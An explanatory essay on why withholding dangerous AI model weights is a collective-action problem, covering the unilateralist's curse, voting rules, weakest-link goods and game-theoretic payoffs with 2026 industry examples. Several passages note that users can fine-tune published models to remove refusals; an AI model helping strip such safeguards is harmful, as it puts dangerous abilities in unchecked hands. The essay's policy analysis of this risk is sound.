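# Unilateral release and the collective-action problem in withholding AI model weights

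## What withholding weights means, and who could release them

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights file and enough computing power can run and alter the model. A developer can publish the file for anyone to download, which is called an open-weight release, or withhold it by keeping it private. A developer that withholds the weights may still let people use the model in other ways.

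A developer that judges a model too dangerous to publish can withhold it without asking anyone. This keeps the dangerous ability out of public reach only as long as every other developer with a similar model does the same. Economists and political scientists call this a collective-action problem, in which many parties share an interest in a result that none of them can secure alone. By December 2026, about a dozen companies in the United States, China and France were training models at or near the leading edge.

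### Weights, downloads and hosted access

A large model has hundreds of billions or trillions of weights, also called parameters. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Even at that size, the weights are an ordinary computer file that people can copy like any other.

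Running the model file takes more hardware than copying it. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each can run that model, which has 816 billion parameters. At one byte per weight, the file fills about 816 gigabytes, and the two machines together have about 1,000. Kimi K3 would need about 2,800 gigabytes at the same precision, so it would need a server. People who don't own a server can rent one or pay a company that runs published models for customers. Meta named seven such companies that offered Muse Spark Open on the day of its release.

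In AI, "open source" mostly means open weights, as People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) points out. Developers who publish weights often keep the training data to themselves, so outsiders can use and modify the finished model but could not rebuild it. Modifying it is usually enough, and the main method is fine-tuning, a short round of further training on new examples, which costs a tiny fraction of the original training. A team in Singapore, for example, adapted Alibaba's Qwen model to the languages of Southeast Asia. Users can also train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

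Hosted access is the other way to offer a model. The developer keeps the weights, and users reach the model through a website or a programming interface. Every request passes through computers the developer controls or rents, so the developer can filter requests, keep logs, close accounts, correct a fault for all users at once, or switch the model off. DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese developer, made routine use of this control in September 2026, when it announced that from a set hour every request for its older V4-Pro model would go to the newer V4.1-Flash. Customers of its hosted service had no say. But DeepSeek had also published the weights of V4, so people who had downloaded them could keep running the old model for as long as they liked.

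A developer can delete a published model from the download site, but nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Anyone with a copy can run it, change it, and repost it elsewhere.

Some developers release weights under a licence that restricts their use. Such terms may influence a company with something to lose in court, but they are no obstacle to a person who already intends to commit a crime. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) lists the conditions in Meta's licence: products must display the words "Built with Muse", companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement, and users must accept a policy on permitted uses. Lambert expects many users to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. DeepSeek published the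 October 2026 version of V4.1-Flash under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

The two forms of access often come one after the other. Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November. By 5 November they were on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). For about twelve days, Moonshot could watch how people used the model and could still have decided to withhold the weights.

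### What a capability threshold is

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability above which a developer or government says a model's weights should stay private. The usual example is biological weapons. A developer might decide never to release the weights of a model that gives someone with an undergraduate biology degree real help towards making a known pathogen that spreads between people.

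To judge whether a new model gives "real help", the developer has to ask what it adds to textbooks, search engines and models already in circulation, which also help a little. This addition is the model's marginal risk. One way to measure it is to give two groups of novices the same laboratory or planning tasks, let one group use the model and the other only the internet, and compare how far each group gets. If the developer is thinking of publishing the weights, it should test a version of the model with the refusals trained out, because a determined user will make that version.

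There is no common threshold for releasing weights, and developers set their own. Meta evaluated Muse Spark Open against an internal framework covering "the most severe risks" and concluded that it met the conditions for release. Meta also gave the model extra safety training, because a downloaded copy doesn't come with the filters that surround a hosted one. The model card, the technical description that accompanies the weights, recommends that users add their own guardrails.

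Moonshot measured itself against something else. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for K3.1 Pro, with the aim of not pushing the limits of what freely available models could do. Constantin gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts (unpublished) | 90.5% |
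| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (already public) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as published | 81% |
| Kimi K3 (already public) | 33.3% |

The cuts lowered the score by nearly ten points, but the published model still solved well over twice as many tasks as K3 had a few months before. It could meet Moonshot's standard only because DeepSeek had already published a slightly stronger model, and such a standard rises whenever any developer publishes a more dangerous model. A fixed threshold, such as the one about the biology graduate, does not move, although a developer may still be tempted to abandon it once a rival has crossed it.

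### The developers

A capable developer is an organisation able to train a model above the threshold in question, so which developers count as capable depends on the ability being measured. For example, in tests that Amazon (2026) ran for the launch of its own model, Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 77.9% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 71.3%. But on a benchmark of scientific work, K3.1 Pro scored 35.7% and Opus 5.5 scored 61.2%. A company might therefore count as a capable developer for a threshold about hacking but not for one about biology.

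The table lists eleven developers that are plausible candidates for one threshold or another, with their release practice as of December 2026.

| Developer | Country | Release practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | United States | Withholds the weights of all its Claude models; hosted access only |
| OpenAI | United States | Withholds its leading models; published two smaller ones (gpt-oss) in August 2025 |
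| Google | United States | Withholds its Gemini models; publishes a smaller series, Gemma |
| Meta | United States | Mixed: published Muse Spark Open in October 2026, withholds the stronger Muse Wonder |
| Amazon | United States | Published Ergo on 1 December 2026 |
| Mistral | France | Published Mistral Large 4 in autumn 2026 |
| DeepSeek | China | Published V4.1-Flash in September 2026 and an updated version in October |
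| Moonshot AI | China | Published Kimi K3 in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in November |
| Alibaba | China | Mixed: has published many Qwen models, withholds its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max |
| Z.ai | China | Published GLM-5.3, a model from August 2026 |
| MiniMax | China | Published its M2 model in October 2025 |

The list is not complete. Reflection, a young American company, also released its first model, Beam, with open weights in October 2026. Before Beam and Muse Spark Open came out, Lambert counted more than twenty Chinese open-weight models that were better than the best Western one.

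The table divides only partly along national lines. Krywko (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*, contrasts Moonshot with the leading American developers, who keep their weights private. But Meta and Amazon publish theirs, and in November 2026 Alibaba stopped doing so for its best model. The companies that publish weights are also too close to the closed developers in capability to be ignored. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis gave Moonshot's K3.1 Pro 55 points on its general index in October, two more than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon and three fewer than Claude Opus 5.5. The closed developers have since released stronger models, and how long open models take to catch up varies with the ability.

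These practices are also unstable. In July 2026, Xinhua reported Alibaba's announcement that it would soon publish the weights of Qwen3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. Less than four months later, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, a model of the same size, and withheld the weights, according to Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) describes the opposite change at Baidu, another large Chinese company, which moved from a closed strategy to publishing some of its flagship models. In September, Meta would not say whether it would open its Muse Spark 1.3 model, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. Six weeks later, it published a different model. The evidence for MiniMax in the table is more than a year old, long enough for a policy to change in this industry. A plan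 that relies on a developer's current practice should allow for that practice to change within a year, since companies have commercial and political motives for publishing as well as views about safety.

### One release supplies everyone

A capability threshold holds worldwide only if every capable developer honours it. Suppose all eleven companies in the table could train a model that gives the biology graduate real help, and ten of them withhold the weights. If the eleventh publishes its weights, the graduate can download that model. The other ten still control their own models, but the ability they wanted to restrict is now publicly available.

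Something similar happened with coding in November 2026, though few people would call the level of ability involved catastrophic. When Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max, Kimi K3.1 Pro had been available for download for more than a week. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of how well models carry out programming tasks on their own, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 and Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2, according to figures Stan reports from Alibaba's own charts. Whatever Alibaba's reasons, withholding Qwen4-Max could not keep that level of programming skill from anyone with the hardware to run Kimi. For programming, K3.1 Pro was a comparable model, meaning an open-weight model close enough in a given ability to serve the same use or misuse.

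Careless hosted access creates a milder version of the problem. If one company offers a dangerous model through its website with poor safeguards, people can misuse it there, however careful other companies are. But the company can tighten its filters the next day, or a government can order it to. After an open-weight release, no single company controls access to the model, so a mistaken decision to release it can't be corrected this way. Each new company that learns to train such a model also has to decide whether to withhold its weights, and the number of these companies has been growing.

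Publishing weights is not generally a mistake. Models below the threshold don't raise this problem, and releasing their weights lets a hospital keep patient records on its own machines or gives a small company a capable model it couldn't afford to train. A developer that publishes may also have examined the danger carefully and concluded in good faith that its model falls below the threshold, as Meta did. But its conclusion decides the matter for everyone else, including those who examined a similar model and concluded the opposite.

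Three questions follow: why restraint fails even among developers who would all rather avoid the harm, what a developer achieves by withholding its weights when others do not, and what could make restraint hold. Possible answers to the last are promises among companies, export controls, limits on hosting and computing power, and agreements between governments.

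## Why well-meaning developers release too often: the unilateralist's curse

A developer who is neither greedy nor reckless can still publish a dangerous model by mistake. If several developers can publish and they disagree about the danger, the most optimistic one decides for all. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this tendency the unilateralist's curse and modelled it mathematically. In one of their examples, twenty countries can each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth goes ahead and the temperature falls for everybody. They also cite real cases, such as the landowner who brought rabbits to Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm.

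### The model

The unilateralist's curse model describes a group of agents who share one goal, the common good. Any of them can take a certain action alone, and the action has the same value whoever takes it. No agent knows that value exactly, so each estimates it with some random error. The errors are independent, and each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. An agent acts if its estimate is above zero. Here the agents are capable developers, and the action is publishing the weights of an AI model at a given level of ability.

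Developers acting in good faith can easily disagree in this way. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compared four policies for a model that could help both attackers and defenders: controlled access, a head start for defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. Each policy came out best under some assumptions. The best choice depended heavily on how quickly attackers and defenders could get a similar ability elsewhere, which developers can only guess.

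Suppose that a release would in fact do harm, and let p be the probability that any one developer mistakenly judges it beneficial. That developer holds back with probability 1 − p. Because the errors are independent, all N developers hold back with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The release happens unless every one of them holds back, so:

P(release) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

To calculate an example value of p, suppose the true value of the release is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The harm is then about as large as a typical misjudgement. A developer judges the release beneficial only if its error exceeds +1, which happens 16% of the time.

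| Developers able to release | Chance that at least one does |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 11 | 85% |

Better judgement helps less than one might expect. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about groups that campaign for the welfare of AI systems, works through a case with ten organisations. If each errs 10% of the time, the chance that none of them makes the mistake is about 35%. If they invite criticism of their plans and cut the error rate to 3%, that chance rises to about 74%, which still leaves about a one in four chance that at least one makes the mistake. The earlier table of release practices lists eleven developers, but nobody knows their real error rate.

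Errors in the other direction do much less damage. If the true value is +1, some developers will be too pessimistic and hold back, but another can publish instead, and with five developers the chance that at least one does is above 99.9%. When an overly optimistic developer publishes a harmful model, the others can't reverse the release, because copies of the weights are already in circulation. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse also affects actions people can undo, but less severely.

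Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse. If bidders estimate the value of an oil field independently, their average estimate may be accurate, but the highest bidder wins and has probably overestimated. In the example above, the highest of five estimates lies on average 1.16 above the true value. For a release worth −1, the highest of the five developers' estimates will therefore average +0.16, even though none of the developers tends to overestimate.

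If developers do lean towards optimism, the problem gets worse. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, points out that even a single agent may then go ahead wrongly. If developers lean towards pessimism instead, the curse can help for a while by offsetting their excessive caution. The model leaves out commercial motives for publishing, which are a separate problem.

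### Five developers and one decision

How much harm the curse does depends on the alternative. Suppose a release is equally likely to be good (+1) or bad (−1), and withholding is worth 0. Five developers independently judge whether the release would be good, and each is right 80% of the time.

If any developer may release, a good model stays private only when all five misjudge it, with probability 0.2^5, or 0.0003. A bad model stays private only when all five judge it correctly, with probability 0.8^5, or 0.33. So the developers release almost every good model and 67% of the bad ones. The expected value is 0.5 × 0.9997 − 0.5 × 0.672, or 0.16.

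If a release requires a majority, at least three of the five must favour it. That happens for 94% of good models and 6% of bad ones, which raises the expected value to 0.44, compared with 0.50 under perfect knowledge.

Requiring all five to agree brings the value back down to 0.16, which in this example is the same as when any one of them can release. The developers release almost no bad models, but they also withhold 67% of the good ones. Bostrom and colleagues treat vetoes as the same problem in reverse, because the most pessimistic party decides. Their example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution.

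The table gives the results for every voting rule. In the last column, a bad release costs 10 instead of 1.

| Developers who must agree | Good models released | Bad models released | Expected value, harm of −1 | Expected value, harm of −10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any one | 99.97% | 67.2% | 0.16 | −2.86 |
| Two | 99.3% | 26.3% | 0.37 | −0.82 |
| Three (majority) | 94.2% | 5.8% | 0.44 | 0.18 |
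| Four | 73.7% | 0.7% | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| All five | 32.8% | 0.03% | 0.16 | 0.16 |

A mistaken release could do far more harm than a mistaken refusal to release. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives the example of a model with expert knowledge of virology, which might enable untrained people to engineer catastrophic biological weapons. Later improvements can also make a published model more capable than it was when the developer tested it.

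With a harm of −10, the best rule is to release only if at least four of the five developers favour it. The odds that the model is good start out even. Each favourable verdict multiplies them by four, because a developer is four times as likely to be right as wrong, and each unfavourable verdict divides them by four. A bad release does ten times as much harm as a good one does good, so the odds must be better than 10 to 1 to justify release. A vote of three to two gives odds of only 4 to 1, while a vote of four to one gives 64 to 1.

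The same arithmetic shows that the figure of −2.86 assumes developers don't weigh the stakes. A developer that is right 80% of the time can reach odds of only 4 to 1 on its own verdict, so if it weighed the stakes, it would never release such a model alone, and the expected value would be 0. The five can do better by pooling their verdicts, because they can then safely release some good models that none of them could justify releasing alone.

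Economists studied this trade-off decades before it came up for AI. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, compared organisations in which either of two reviewers can approve a project with organisations in which both must. If each reviewer approves a project with probability p, it passes with probability p(2 − p) under the either-reviewer rule and p² under the both-reviewer rule. With reviewers who are right 80% of the time, the either-reviewer rule passes 96% of good projects and 36% of bad ones, while the both-reviewer rule passes 64% of good projects and 4% of bad ones. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the analysis to committees and worked out how the best level of consensus depends on the two kinds of error, rejecting good projects and approving bad ones.

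Their work does not favour caution in general. In their 1984 working paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz judged that the conditions under which the either-reviewer rule does better seem more plausible than those under which it does worse. But they had ordinary economic projects in mind, and a firm that backs a bad project usually loses a limited sum. The curse does the most harm when one mistake can outweigh many successes.

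### Three remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which an agent in this position should reduce its "likelihood of unilaterally undertaking or spoiling the initiative" until the group as a whole can expect to act neither too often nor too seldom. The principle applies to vetoes as well as releases, and it doesn't require everyone to agree with the majority. They describe three ways of following it.

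In collective deliberation, the developers share their data and reasoning before any of them acts. One may have found a danger that the others missed, or discovered that a worrying test result was an error. But deliberation takes time, and the developers may not know who else has a similar model. Sharing can also be dangerous, because explaining exactly how a model helps with a pathogen might require revealing some of the method. And people often still disagree after seeing all the evidence.

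**Meta-rationality.** A developer can correct for the curse without talking to anyone, by asking when its decision would make a difference. Its decision matters only if all the others hold back, since otherwise someone else would publish anyway, and in that case they have probably all judged the release harmful. Sensible bidders at an auction make a similar correction when they bid less than their own estimate of an item's value.

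Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an agent's estimate should be before it acts, assuming the true values and the errors both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. Four developers who followed this rule would release a model with a true value of −1 about 9% of the time, compared with 50% if each released on any positive estimate. They would still release a model with a true value of +1 about 94% of the time.

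*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes this reasoning further. Suppose five developers are each right 80% of the time, and one of them favours release but assumes that the other four have judged against it. The probability that the model is good is then only 1 in 65, so the developer should stay silent. But if every developer reasons this way, they will all stay silent whatever they think, and their silence is no longer evidence about the model. The developer then has only its own favourable verdict to go on, so it should publish, and the argument starts again.

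Game theory resolves this circular reasoning by having each developer that favours release publish only with a certain probability. The essay gives a probability of about 15% for fifteen agents who are each right 75% of the time. For the five developers here, the best probability is 44%. They would then release 37% of bad models, down from 67%, and 89% of good ones, for an expected value of 0.26. The share of bad models released would stay near 37% however many developers joined, whereas it would approach 100% if each developer published whenever it favoured release.

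The curse reaches full strength only when developers ignore what their own position implies. But even the ideal strategy falls well short of a majority vote, at 0.44, and it requires deciding by lottery, which a company's board seems unlikely to do.

Experiments suggest that people don't allow enough for the possibility that others know more than they do. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including AI researchers, elected policymakers, doctors and lawyers. Participants often imposed a risky event on the group when their own information only slightly favoured it. Fear of sole responsibility for a bad outcome discouraged them, but usually not enough to offset this tendency. It did reduce the tendency when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. The dozen or so companies that train leading models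 are in a fairly similar position, so the formula alone may overstate their willingness to publish.

In one of the experiments, a group had to open Box B if any member chose it, and otherwise opened Box A. Each member received a private hint about which box held the reward and was told the chance that the hint was right. Baldava's *Unilateralist* simulates this game with figures that roughly match the published data. For a small reward, the simulated players choose Box B only if they are at least about 76% sure in a group of three, and about 77% sure in a group of forty. The best strategy would raise this threshold from about 75% in the smaller group to 96% in the larger one.

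Under moral deference, a developer keeps its own opinion but leaves the decision to the group. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". They point out that even an arbitrary rule would work, such as letting the tallest person decide. With five developers and a harm of −1, letting one named developer decide for everyone has an expected value of 0.30, almost double the value when any of them may release. A majority vote does better still. If a vote is impossible, each developer can try to predict how the others would vote and act on that prediction.

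Existing laws can serve the same purpose, but mostly within one country. If each country's developers defer to their own government, the government with the most favourable view of release decides for the world, so the unilateralist's curse applies to governments instead of developers.

A vote also requires deciding who should take part. If only capable developers can vote, this excludes organisations that never learned to build such models because they considered them too dangerous, as well as almost everyone who would live with the consequences. On the other hand, Bostrom and colleagues doubt that a participant who intends to go ahead whatever the result should have a vote. Such a participant can also make the vote ineffective by publishing alone.

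### When developers make the same mistakes

The formula assumes that each developer's errors are independent, but in practice they won't be entirely. If all five developers rely on the same test, which is right 80% of the time, they will all be right or all be wrong, and the chance that they release a bad model is 20%, the same as for one developer. If they share a verdict half the time and judge independently the other half, the chance is 44%, compared with 67% if they always judge independently.

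Shared errors also make majority voting less effective. In the mixed case, the expected value of a majority vote falls from 0.44 to 0.37. If the developers always share a verdict, it falls to 0.30, because the vote then adds nothing to a single developer's judgment. A vote can't correct an error that every developer makes, though Bostrom and colleagues cite earlier work showing that majority votes can tolerate some correlation.

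AI developers' judgments of risk are probably somewhat correlated, because they read the same research, run similar tests and examine one another's models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes how OpenAI tested its larger open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, before releasing it in August 2025. On questions about practical laboratory biology, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot scored about the same. If questions like these understate the real danger, every developer that uses them will underestimate it too. A better test would then be the solution, and adding more voters would achieve little.

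Differences in care between developers, by contrast, make a harmful release more likely. If four developers each have a 5% chance of wrongly favouring a harmful release and the fifth has a 50% chance, the chance that at least one releases is 59%. If all five had the average error rate of 14%, it would be 53%. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* adds that the one who acts alone is more likely to be unreliable and may also carry out the action less well. For example, a developer that misjudges the danger of its model may also have put less work into the model's safeguards.

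### Is the curse a problem in practice?

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepted the mathematics but argued that society already deals with the problem in many areas. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. Markets even benefit when entrepreneurs try ideas that most people consider worthless. Armstrong thought the curse mattered most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and said that future AI combined all three.

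An open-weight release has no equivalent of the later drug trials, because nobody can recall the weights after discovering a danger. Armstrong's reassurance therefore applies better to hosted access.

Bostrom and colleagues concede a more awkward objection, that the principle of conformity might have done more harm than good in the past, since mavericks and dissidents brought about much of what people now regard as progress. In their 2013 version, they admit that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. In the 2016 version, they discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have opposed the leak.

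They reply that people may remember the successful mavericks and forget the others, or that pressure to conform may have been so strong that the curse usefully offset it. The 2013 version adds that all those decisions may have amounted to one large bet on science, which happened to turn out well. If the good record was luck, people should adopt the principle now, but if the curse was offsetting too much conformity, they should adopt it only where that pressure has faded.

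Hornbein (2020), in *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*, thinks the pressure to conform is as strong as ever. People who dissent still risk punishment and lost funding. Finding better ways of doing things is already difficult, and a general principle of conformity would make progress harder. Hornbein recommends arguing about the specific harm of an action instead, except in areas such as weapons technology. Even there, Hornbein thinks people understand the harms well enough that altruists acting alone play at most a minor part.

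This exception covers the models that a capability threshold is meant to catch, but Hornbein's reason for not worrying about it is weaker for those models. Everyone may understand that a pandemic would be terrible and still disagree about whether a particular model brings one closer. Developers are under pressure to publish as well as to conform. Hornbein's argument is convincing for the great majority of models, which are well below any such threshold, because a mistake does limited harm and requiring agreement would delay many useful releases.

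A law could set which releases are allowed without requiring agreement on every model. The blogger srconstantin (2019) notes in *Against Multilateralism* that requiring consensus burdens every action, because people must deliberate and may never agree, whereas a law burdens only the acts it forbids. A ban on publishing weights above a stated threshold would still allow other releases, but it would need to apply in every country with a capable developer.

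Conformity could also give more power to those who already have it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of mafia bosses, whom society would rather see quarrel than cooperate. If leading AI companies agreed to withhold their weights, they might reduce a real danger, but they would also protect themselves from free competition, and outsiders would struggle to tell which was the motive. The principle of conformity assumes that its followers are acting for the common good. A reader commenting on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* made the same point about Galileo and the Church, who disagreed about what the common good was.

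## When developers' interests differ

In the unilateralist's curse, every developer wants what is best for the world, and mistakes come only from misjudging the danger. Real developers also gain customers, money or national standing by publishing. In the earlier example, a release was worth −1 to the world and each developer wrongly favoured it 16% of the time. If each developer also receives a private gain from publishing that it values at 0.5 on the same scale, it will publish whenever its estimate is above −0.5, which happens 31% of the time. With five developers, the chance that at least one publishes rises from 58% to 84%.

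Better information can't fully solve this problem. If a perfect test removed every error, developers acting only for the common good would never publish this model, but a developer with a private gain above 1 would still publish it, knowing how much harm to expect.

### What developers gain by publishing

An open release can get a young company noticed. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that the attention DeepSeek received showed other Chinese start-ups how publishing could help them find investment and talent. Releasing the weights also eases their shortage of chips, because users and hosting companies can then supply the hardware to run the model. A company that uses its own chips to answer users' requests has fewer left to train its next model, and US export controls make more chips hard to buy.

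Wide adoption can bring in money even though the weights are free. Alibaba gives Qwen away to draw customers to its cloud-computing business, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026). *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US government commission on China, reports that people had posted more than 100,000 modified versions of Qwen on Hugging Face by March 2026. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement, and Sharma cites reports that revenue from Moonshot's own API tripled after the release. Mistral also reserves some hosting income for itself, with a licence for Large 4 that is free unless the user sells hosting of the model, according to *Mistral Large 4* (KIberblick, 2026).

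Amazon says it released Ergo because customers want to run a model on their own hardware or adapt it to their own data. But Amazon also sells hosted access to Ergo, and people who try the free weights may later pay for a faster version. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, describes one that runs on Amazon's own chips and produces 2,200 tokens, or short pieces of text, per second, compared with a little over 400 for the standard hosted version.

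Publishing weights can also undercut rivals. Companies that host an open model compete on price, so a closed developer finds it harder to charge much more for similar ability. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the same score on Artificial Analysis's general index, but Luong puts their prices at $1.20 and $4.81 per million tokens. Six months later, Amazon's technology chief, Werner Vogels, told Fortune (2026) that companies were shifting towards cheaper open models.

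National prestige matters to governments and to the companies that want their support. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) describes AI models as "a form of soft power" and presents gpt-oss as an incentive for undecided countries to build on American technology. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Fortune (2025) much the same. Mistral promotes Large 4 as "sovereign AI", a European-trained model that customers can run themselves. Webster thinks open releases have earned China goodwill abroad and shown that it was not as far behind as many people thought.

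Commercial interest can favour withholding too. Luong says the leading American developers keep their weights private partly to protect what they have learned about training. As long as this is profitable, they will withhold their weights without any agreement, but they might stop if open models became more profitable. Luong leaves open whether Chinese companies publish their weights by preference or because they lack chips. If the shortage is the main reason, a company that obtained enough chips would have less reason to publish.

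### Withholding as a weakest-link good

Economists call a shared benefit a weakest-link good if whoever contributes least sets its level. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared such goods with ordinary public goods, for which contributions add up, and with best-shot goods, for which only the largest contribution counts. For a weakest-link good:

X = min(x₁, x₂, …, x_N)

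Here xᵢ is the contribution of party i, and X is the amount of the good that everyone gets. For model weights, xᵢ can stand for the strictness of developer i's capability threshold. A single developer that publishes everything reduces X to zero.

Hirshleifer concluded that people undersupply weakest-link goods less than ordinary ones, where contributions add up and someone who gives nothing can still enjoy what others provide. Someone who gives nothing toward a weakest-link good loses it too. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) later supported this with experiments in which participants relied on others' contributions least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule.

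This is encouraging only if each party values the good more than whatever it could gain by destroying it. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett discusses a case where that is doubtful. A pathogen that terrorists release in one country threatens all the others, so defence against bioterrorism is a weakest-link good. But each country receives only a fraction of the worldwide benefit of prevention and can't rely on the others to do their part. Barrett therefore expects countries to spend too little on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines. A developer that publishes a dangerous model is in a similar position, since it keeps the gain and most of the victims are elsewhere.

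### Two games

Suppose developers A and B can both train a dangerous model. If one publishes alone, it gains 3 units of business. If both publish, they share the customers and gain 1 unit each. Any release also harms each developer by some amount, through damage to its country, its reputation or people it cares about. A second release does no further harm.

If the harm costs each developer 2, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first in each pair.

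| | B withholds | B releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A withholds** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **A releases** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B withholds, A gets 1 by releasing and 0 by withholding. If B releases, A gets −1 by releasing and −2 by withholding. A therefore does better by releasing in either case, and so does B, although both would prefer that neither release. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise from B to withhold doesn't help, because A would gain by releasing even if it were certain B would keep the promise.

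Now suppose the harm costs each developer 4 and the business gains stay the same.

| | B withholds | B releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A withholds** | 0, 0 | −4, −1 |
| **A releases** | −1, −4 | −3, −3 |

If A is sure that B will withhold, it prefers to withhold too, because 0 is better than −1. If it expects B to release, it prefers to release, because −3 is better than −4. This is an assurance game, in which both developers want to withhold but fear of the other's release can lead both to release.

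In this second game, A should withhold only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to withhold too. This condition is harder to meet when there are more developers. If A faces ten others, and its payoffs depend only on whether at least one of them releases, it must be more than 50% sure that all ten will withhold. If the ten decide independently and are equally likely to withhold, each must be at least 93% likely to do so. Fairly modest doubts about one another could therefore lead eleven developers to release even if they would all rather withhold.

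The two games need different solutions. In the assurance game, developers need good evidence that the others are withholding. In the prisoner's dilemma, they need a penalty or payment that makes releasing less attractive. If the harm to each developer is less than 1, both are better off when both publish than when neither does. They then have no reason to agree to withhold, and only outsiders, who bear the rest of the harm, would want to stop them.

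The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, changed countries' payoffs by restricting trade between members and non-members. Once most countries had joined, the rest did better by joining than by staying out. According to Barrett, this turned a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which countries only had to coordinate. *Coordination vs. voluntarism and enforcement in sustaining international environmental cooperation* argues that states generally find this much easier than enforcing an agreement against their own interests.

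### Which game are developers playing?

Barrett gives a test for disease eradication, another weakest-link good. Suppose every country but one has eliminated the disease. If the last country would gain by eliminating it too, the countries face a coordination problem. If it would not, even though all countries would be better off without the disease, they face a prisoner's dilemma. For weights, the test is whether the last capable developer would withhold if it knew all the others were doing so.

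Smallpox eradication passed this test, because the last country to eliminate the disease could stop paying for vaccination. Eradication cost about $100 million more than ordinary control and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year, yet the campaign nearly failed because some poor countries couldn't afford their part and donors were slow to help. Countries also had a reason to eliminate smallpox at home whatever others did, whereas a developer that withholds a dangerous model isn't protected if someone else publishes one. So even if developers are in an assurance game, restraint may be harder to achieve than eradicating smallpox was.

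We can learn little from past releases about which game developers are in, because most of the models were not dangerous enough to test it. A developer that expects little harm will publish in either game if it benefits from doing so. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained versions of it on biology and cybersecurity data and removed their refusals. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reports that these versions did not reach the company's "high" level of capability, which informed the decision to publish. Webster infers that Chinese officials did not see an unacceptable risk in DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3, since they could have stopped those releases.

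Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro are more informative, because Moonshot based them on a standard that depended on what others had published. A developer in an assurance game might behave this way. But according to Sharma, American officials had discussed sanctions and trade restrictions after the release of Kimi K3. Moonshot may have wanted to avoid these, in which case its restraint would last only as long as the threat did.

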